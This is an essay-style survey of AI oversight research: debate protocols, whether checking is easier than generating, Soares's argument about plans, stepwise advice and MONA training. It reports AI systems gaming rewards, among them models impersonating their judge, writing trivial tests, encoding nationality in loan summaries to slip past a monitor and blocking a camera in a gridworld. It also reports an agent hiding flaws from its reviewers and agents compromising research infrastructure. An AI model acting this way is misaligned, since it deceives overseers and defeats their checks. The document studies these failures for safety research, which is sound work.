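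Stability means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some small number ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4. A chain of steps that must all hold is the worst case, because its ρ is as large as the number of claims in the split, and the protocol saves nothing over checking the whole argument. A judge who uses the protocol has to reject unstable arguments even when they are true. An early version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and three of the six researchers later corrected the definition.

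### Experiments with debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. They arranged for about half of these judges to start with a wrong belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, did not help.

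AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may partly explain the difference. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticisms instead of repeating them. One round of criticism gave almost all the benefit. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this was closer to assisted marking than to debate, since the critic was free to agree. The experimenters accepted that it wasn't adversarial.

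A judge is harder to rely on during training, because a model trained against it can learn its weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that models will become convincing faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model can learn to fool its judge even in mathematics. They trained a model to solve problems, with the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as its only reward. Before long, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. When they also trained a critic to attack the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for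 a model trained on the correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words because, without a limit, it learned to win by overwhelming the judge with long criticisms. They expect this to be the default outcome of training with debate. They knew the right answers to their test problems, so they could see the failure and correct for it. When nobody knows the answer to a question, it may be impossible to tell whether the model has improved or the judge has stopped working.

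### Is checking easier than finding?

John Wentworth disputes the general principle behind these methods, that checking an answer is easier than finding one. He argues that people take this intuition from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. A single line of code is enough, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

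One commenter replied that nobody needs to judge every program, because a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can ask for a simpler one. This works less well when the supplier may be trying to deceive the customer, since the next program may be a better deception. It is also easier to write something safe than to recognise it, because a writer can choose methods they understand and a checker can't.

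The dispute extended to everyday products, which Wentworth thinks have many flaws that buyers never notice. Another commenter answered that a refrigerator's hidden flaws matter here only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Software is a harder case for the optimists. Someone who pays a contractor for a large piece of code needs to know whether it has security holes, and describing what the code should do precisely enough for a program to check it may take as long as writing the code.

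In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike grants that people are bad at finding bugs. But he thinks that if a second model points to a possible bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it unaided. This is a good argument for using critics, but they have the same limit as cross-examination, because the second model has to find the bug first.

The two sides disagree about how often people can check the properties they care about, though neither holds that checking is always easier or always harder. An operator can reject an answer they doubt, which protects against bad answers but also discards some good ones.

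### Proofs, designs and plans

Some valuable answers are much easier to check than others. Formal proofs are easy to check once people agree on the statement being proved. Designs can be checked only for what tests measure, so an antibody that attaches to its target in the laboratory may still fail as a medicine.

Strategic plans are the hardest to check. Since a company can't test one without starting to carry it out, it has to rely on judges' opinions, and judges with similar training are likely to miss the same flaws. If the Wentworth character in Raemon's dialogue is right that hardly any plan works, good plans are also rare. Sampling works worst when good answers are both rare and hard to check, because the rarer they are, the fewer bad ones a verifier can pass and still be useful.

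Even a perfect check limits only which answers people accept, not how the oracle produces them. If two oracles submit the same Lean proof, one from memory and the other after planning towards an aim of its own, the proof is equally sound. The difference could matter for a design, because many designs may pass the same tests and a planning oracle could choose among them for its own reasons. A program, for example, might pass every unit test and still contain a backdoor.

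## Strategic plans and advice given one step at a time

Strategic plans are hard to check, and they may also be impossible to write out in full. In 2022 Nate Soares argued that no oracle, however clever, could write a complete plan for a large undertaking in a chaotic world.

### Plans that are too big to write down

Soares made his argument in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, where he asked readers to imagine replacing a working biologist with a written plan. For every result the biologist might get, the plan needs a branch that specifies the next experiment. Each branch divides again after that experiment, so the plan soon becomes impossibly large.

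A complete plan would also take too long to write. A surprising result often makes a scientist rethink the theory behind the experiments, and the planner would have to do that rethinking for every result that might occur, while the biologist only has to do it for the results that come in. Soares therefore described a reasoner, meaning a person or machine that thinks as events unfold, as a way of compressing a plan. If a reasoner is there to follow it, the plan can use a short instruction such as "Do some science and digest the results."

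In chess, for example, no oracle can list all the moves to play before the game begins, because the list would have to cover too many possible replies. Chess programs avoid this problem by running again after each of the opponent's moves.

Soares concluded that an oracle asked for a plan of this kind can return only four things:

- a message that it found no plan
- a message that it ran out of memory or time
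- a plan that involves building a reasoner and running it as events unfold
- a request for regular observations, in return for which it will suggest one local action at a time, usually without people being able to see why.

An oracle that gives either message is almost useless. If the plan includes a reasoner, people have to make sure that the reasoner is safe, and Soares doubted that the oracle would give them a clean design with readable goals. Nobody knows how to design a mind like that, and he expected that a system able to do so would already be a capable mind, built by a messier route. If the oracle suggests one action at a time, the system is making the decisions, and he thought that calling it an oracle would only reassure people who ought to be worried.

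Soares thought fast trial and error might cure cancer. This approach would avoid the problem, because people can write down the procedure in advance. But he knew of no equally simple way to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

### Counting the branches

Suppose a company wants a plan for entering a new market in 20 stages, and each stage can turn out in three ways. There are 3²⁰ possible courses of events, or about 3.5 billion. The plan needs one instruction for the first stage, three for the second, nine for the third and so on, which comes to

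1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁹ = (3²⁰ − 1)/2 ≈ 1.74 billion instructions.

At 100 instructions a page, the plan would fill about 17 million pages, and the company will follow only 20 of the instructions. If it consults an adviser at each stage instead, the adviser answers 20 questions.

The two methods differ in the same way as searching a sorted list in one round or in many. If the oracle can judge each situation separately, 1.74 billion copies could write the whole plan at once, which would take a huge amount of work but few rounds. The adviser does far less work, but the 20 answers have to come in order because each question includes the latest result. Soares's argument is therefore good support for the premise that useful search is sequential, at least when the world is hard to predict. It also weakens the premise that the oracle has to run the whole sequence internally, because the results that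 each new question depends on come from the company's own experience.

The plan needs 1.74 billion instructions only if every possible history needs its own, and often it doesn't. If the next step depends only on how many stages have gone well, badly or neither, the plan needs 1,540 instructions, which would fit in a booklet. If it depends only on the latest result, 58 are enough.

The author can also leave out unlikely events. If one of the three results has a 90% chance at every stage, a plan that always assumes that result will hold to the end only 12% of the time. A plan that covers every course of events with at most two surprises will hold about 68% of the time, and it has just 801 branches. If a third surprise comes, the company can ask for a new plan.

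### Principles and forcing lines

Soares's readers tested his argument on chess. One thought a talented coach could write instructions for beating that reader at least once, and that instructions for beating a particular expert might also exist if the expert had unnoticed habits. Another pointed out that general principles, such as capturing towards the centre and not moving the pawns in front of the king, already sum up a great deal of chess. This reader doubted that a beginner with a day's worth of such rules could beat even a modest player rated 1200 in a 30-minute game. But the best possible book might contain a hundred new principles, each as useful as the known ones, and nobody has tried very hard to find them.

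A sceptic replied that the reader would still have to supply most of the skill. A beginner with a perfect chess book still has to notice that a capture is available, and can't calculate as far ahead as Magnus Carlsen. The same applies to inexperienced managers with an excellent company manual.

The other suggestion was to look for forcing lines, in which each of the opponent's replies is easy to predict. The sceptic tried this with a database of games, using Carlsen's choices for the first moves. Over six moves of one well-known opening, the expected replies had frequencies of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%. Their product is about 20%, so four games in five would depart from the plan within six moves. Even if every reply were 98% certain, a line of 40 moves would hold only 45% of the time.

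An opponent who suspects a prepared line can also play an odd move to disrupt it. A company's competitors can do the same, but a cell culture doesn't react to an experimenter's plan. Advance plans should therefore work better for laboratory programmes than for business or war, if the range of possible results is small.

Soares accepted that people can compress some plans without using a full reasoner. He said he had mainly wanted to shift attention from the fact that an AI "only generates plans" to how it compressed those plans and what thinking they leave for whoever carries them out.

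### Asking again after each step

Another commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* suggested that a chess oracle might sensibly tell the user to move a pawn, look at the board and then ask for another plan. This is the one-action-at-a-time approach that Soares described. People normally use advisers this way too, asking a question, acting on the answer or testing it, reporting what happened and asking again.

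In this arrangement, part of the serial depth comes from events in the world and people's decisions. Suppose each of the company's 20 stages takes three months, and the oracle thinks for ten minutes at each stage. The whole project takes five years, including three hours and 20 minutes of the oracle's thinking. An oracle 100 times faster would save the company about three hours.

The burden of reviewing each step depends on how quickly results come back. If the company's managers spend two days at each stage reading the advice and deciding what to do, that adds up to 40 days in five years, which is a small amount of time to spend on keeping control. Review takes up a much larger share of the time in research done on a computer. Suppose a project needs 1,000 rounds, and in each one the oracle takes a minute to propose an experiment and the computer takes a minute to run it. The project takes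 about 33 hours. If a person also spends half an hour reviewing each round, it takes 16 times as long, about 533 hours or more than 13 working weeks.

Iteration also depends on people's ability to judge the next step. They can learn from results only if the results come soon enough, and a price cut may look successful for a year before it starts a ruinous price war. People may also fail to see a step's purpose. For example, an oracle trying to help its user beat a grandmaster at chess might suggest asking him about his trip to Madrid, and the user might not realize that the question hints at the grandmaster's affair.

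### Rewarding foresight instead of results

An adviser could learn to make suggestions like the one about Madrid if its trainers rewarded it for winning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts a system so that each action leads to the highest expected total of present and future rewards. If the reward for a win comes at step 20, training strengthens whatever the system did at step 3 that made the win more likely, even if nobody understood why it helped. In MONA, training strengthens an action only according to

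r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for that action and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. Nothing that happens later feeds back into the score. The system can still learn to take steps that pay off in the distant future, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they are likely to. An overseer who knew nothing about the affair would have no reason to give the Madrid question a high score.

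Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings where a system could cheat by using one step to prepare for another. In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards but differed in how far back training credited earlier steps for those rewards.

In one experiment, a language model read a description of a programming task, wrote tests for it and then wrote a program. It received one reward for correct tests and another for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, such as a set in which the right output was always the same. Its programs passed these easily and received high rewards, but did badly on better tests that the experimenters had withheld. With MONA, the model received lower rewards but wrote better programs.

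In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. The experimenters had made up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. After ordinary training, the model almost never set off the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the rewritten text. For one Welsh applicant, who earned $355 a year more than she spent, it wrote approvingly of her low ratio of debt to income. When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote a warning that she had very little money to spare. The model trained with MONA got about the best score possible without using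 nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its results.

The last setting was a simple grid on which a program pushes boxes into a hole. The program is meant to push in one box, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. A program trained to look far ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. A program trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces this experiment, also reports a cheating rate of 0.0% under MONA.

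The overseer's foresight doesn't need to be perfect. When the experimenters added random errors to the approval scores on the grid, they could still get good results without cheating if they let the program look a few steps ahead. But approval has to come from a prediction. In a variant of the loan experiment, they instead gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scored the summary by how well the resulting decision did. The hidden signals came back, because summaries that secretly conveyed the nationality led to better decisions and so got higher approval.

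MONA sacrifices some performance. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo baffled top players with move 37, which turned out to be brilliant. A system trained on human approval would probably never learn to play that move, because no expert would have given it a high score at the time. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They propose MONA for later systems whose strategies nobody can follow, not for current ones, whose cheating people can usually still detect and correct. The company would miss out on any strategy that works but whose point its managers can't see beforehand.

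MONA still allows a system to cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. The system also still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which for a very capable system might mean very small steps and a lot of evaluation. MONA stops this part of the training from rewarding hidden plans, but it doesn't prevent a system from planning ahead if it has learned to do so elsewhere.

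The experiments are small, since the two with language models had only two steps each and the grid is a toy. They are still good evidence that rewarding outcomes can teach a system to use one step to prepare for another in ways that a monitor misses, and that judging each step by foresight can prevent this. But nobody has tested how well people could score the steps of a real five-year strategy.

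### How much steering research systems needed in 2026

Soares thought complete plans were impossible for work like research. By 2026, several groups had published evidence about how much help AI systems need while doing research.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system designed for a mathematician to steer. The mathematician discusses a problem with a coordinating program and approves a list of goals. The coordinator then gives each goal to a separate team of AI agents, which can work for hours. The mathematician can read the teams' reports and send new instructions at any time, and the coordinator asks for help when a team gets stuck.

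Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who tried the system early, used it on an open problem about groups, which are algebraic structures that describe symmetry. You can define a group by listing some basic elements and the equations they satisfy. The problem was whether every finite group has such a list from which you can't remove any equation without making the group infinite. One team tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it. The system first returned a proof in which one of its reviewing agents had found a flaw. Lackenby thought the strategy was very clever, and when he read the reviewer's criticism he realised he knew how to fill the gap. He told the system how, and it wrote out a complete proof.

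The oracle did most of the searching in this case, but a person made the decisive step by recognising a good idea inside a failed answer. Lackenby said the system works best when the user knows the field. Another early user, Semon Rezchikov, quickly learned from the system that an approach he might have spent a week on was a dead end. Zheng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the system's uses, and they say that other mathematicians found it less helpful.

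The system can also work without human help. When Epoch AI tested it this way on 48 problems from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it solved 23, or 48%, which was a record when Zheng and colleagues reported it in May 2026. The language model that most of its agents ran on scored 19%. These problems have definite answers, though. In open-ended work, Zheng and colleagues found that the models were far worse than people at judging what to do when a plan fails. Sometimes an agent that couldn't repair a flawed argument kept rewriting it until the reviewing agents no longer noticed the flaw. They also point out that a system can take minutes to write a 20-page proof that takes an expert days to check.

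Other systems for mathematicians divide the work differently. *MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a system that suggests several proof strategies, which the mathematician edits or merges before picking one to develop. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes work in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, in which no mathematician supplied the next lemma or decided how to use each intermediate result. Astra's solutions to Erdős problems needed no hints either. Mathematics may be unusually favourable to working without guidance, because a system can learn a lot by checking its own steps, without waiting for real-world results.

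OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, mostly to write code and run experiments. Of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. These figures come from OpenAI's own classifier and don't distinguish interventions that rescued a task from those that only sped it up.

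OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. Even if the researchers had done nothing but supervise, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of an agent's work. That is enough time to review a few decisions, but not to follow everything an agent does.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do research with little human help. They gave each of two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of a different unpublished machine-learning paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model and additional money for computing. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice about the research. The original researchers reviewed the agents'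 papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their opening ideas were similar to the researchers'. They went wrong when they had to decide which ideas to keep. One agent had planned about 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have settled the matter, and neither changed course fundamentally afterwards.

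More criticism didn't help. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Even so, the failures suggest where a person's time would be most useful. A supervisor who checked in after ten hours might have spent a few minutes telling both agents to go back to the ideas they had dropped. The experiment didn't include such a supervisor, so we don't know whether the agents would have used the advice well.

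### An agent with human hands

If a company does whatever its oracle suggests at all 20 stages, its human staff seem to make little difference, since they carry out the oracle's choices much as a robot's arms would. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Ngo in 2021, when he said that every output of an AI affects the world, even if its builders describe its work as solving intellectual problems.

This is too strong as a claim about all oracles. A weather oracle that aims only at accuracy forecasts rain when it expects rain, whether the listener will respond by taking an umbrella or staying at home. An agent that wanted the listener to stay at home would choose whichever forecast kept them there, and might predict a thunderstorm to someone who owned a good umbrella. The oracle doesn't become such an agent when people act on its forecasts, although forecasts that make themselves come true are awkward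 cases.

The claim is much stronger for strategic advice. An oracle that picks each suggestion by its predicted effect on the company's profits is a planner, and its predictions must account for how the managers will react. If the managers tend to reject bold proposals, a proposal that looks timid may score better.

The usual reply is that managers, unlike robot arms, can refuse a suggestion, ask for a different one or stop altogether. Advice given in steps gives them repeated opportunities to do so. Suppose a harmful scheme needs three separate steps, and the managers have an even chance of refusing each. If the refusals are independent, the managers will block the scheme seven times out of eight. If whatever disguises one step also disguises the others, they will block it only half the time. The loan experiment is a reason for caution, because each summary looked acceptable to the monitor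 and the harm came from how the next step used it.

OpenAI's intervention figures suggest that people do refuse and redirect in practice, and they can also stop a system. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran much of its training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, but the agents had already done the damage by then. Stopping one system may also just move the work to another. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing it gave to models of that class fell by 59.2% over the following week, but greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

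Companies have reasons to give up these chances to intervene. Branwen argues that competitors will be tempted to remove slow people. His argument is strongest for computer-based research, where a reviewer might slow a project down sixteenfold, and much weaker when every test takes three months. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

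A reviewer can check some rounds and skip others. If the reviewer in the 1,000-round project checks every tenth round instead of every one, the project takes about 83 hours, less than a sixth of the time it takes with full review. The oracle can then take up to ten steps before anyone checks, so this is reasonable only if ten steps can't do serious harm.

Refusing also becomes harder as a project goes on. Managers who understood the first 15 stages can reject the 16th and continue by themselves. But if they followed 15 suggestions without knowing the reasons, they may have factories, contracts and debts that make sense only as part of a plan they have never read, and they would need the oracle's help to get out of it.
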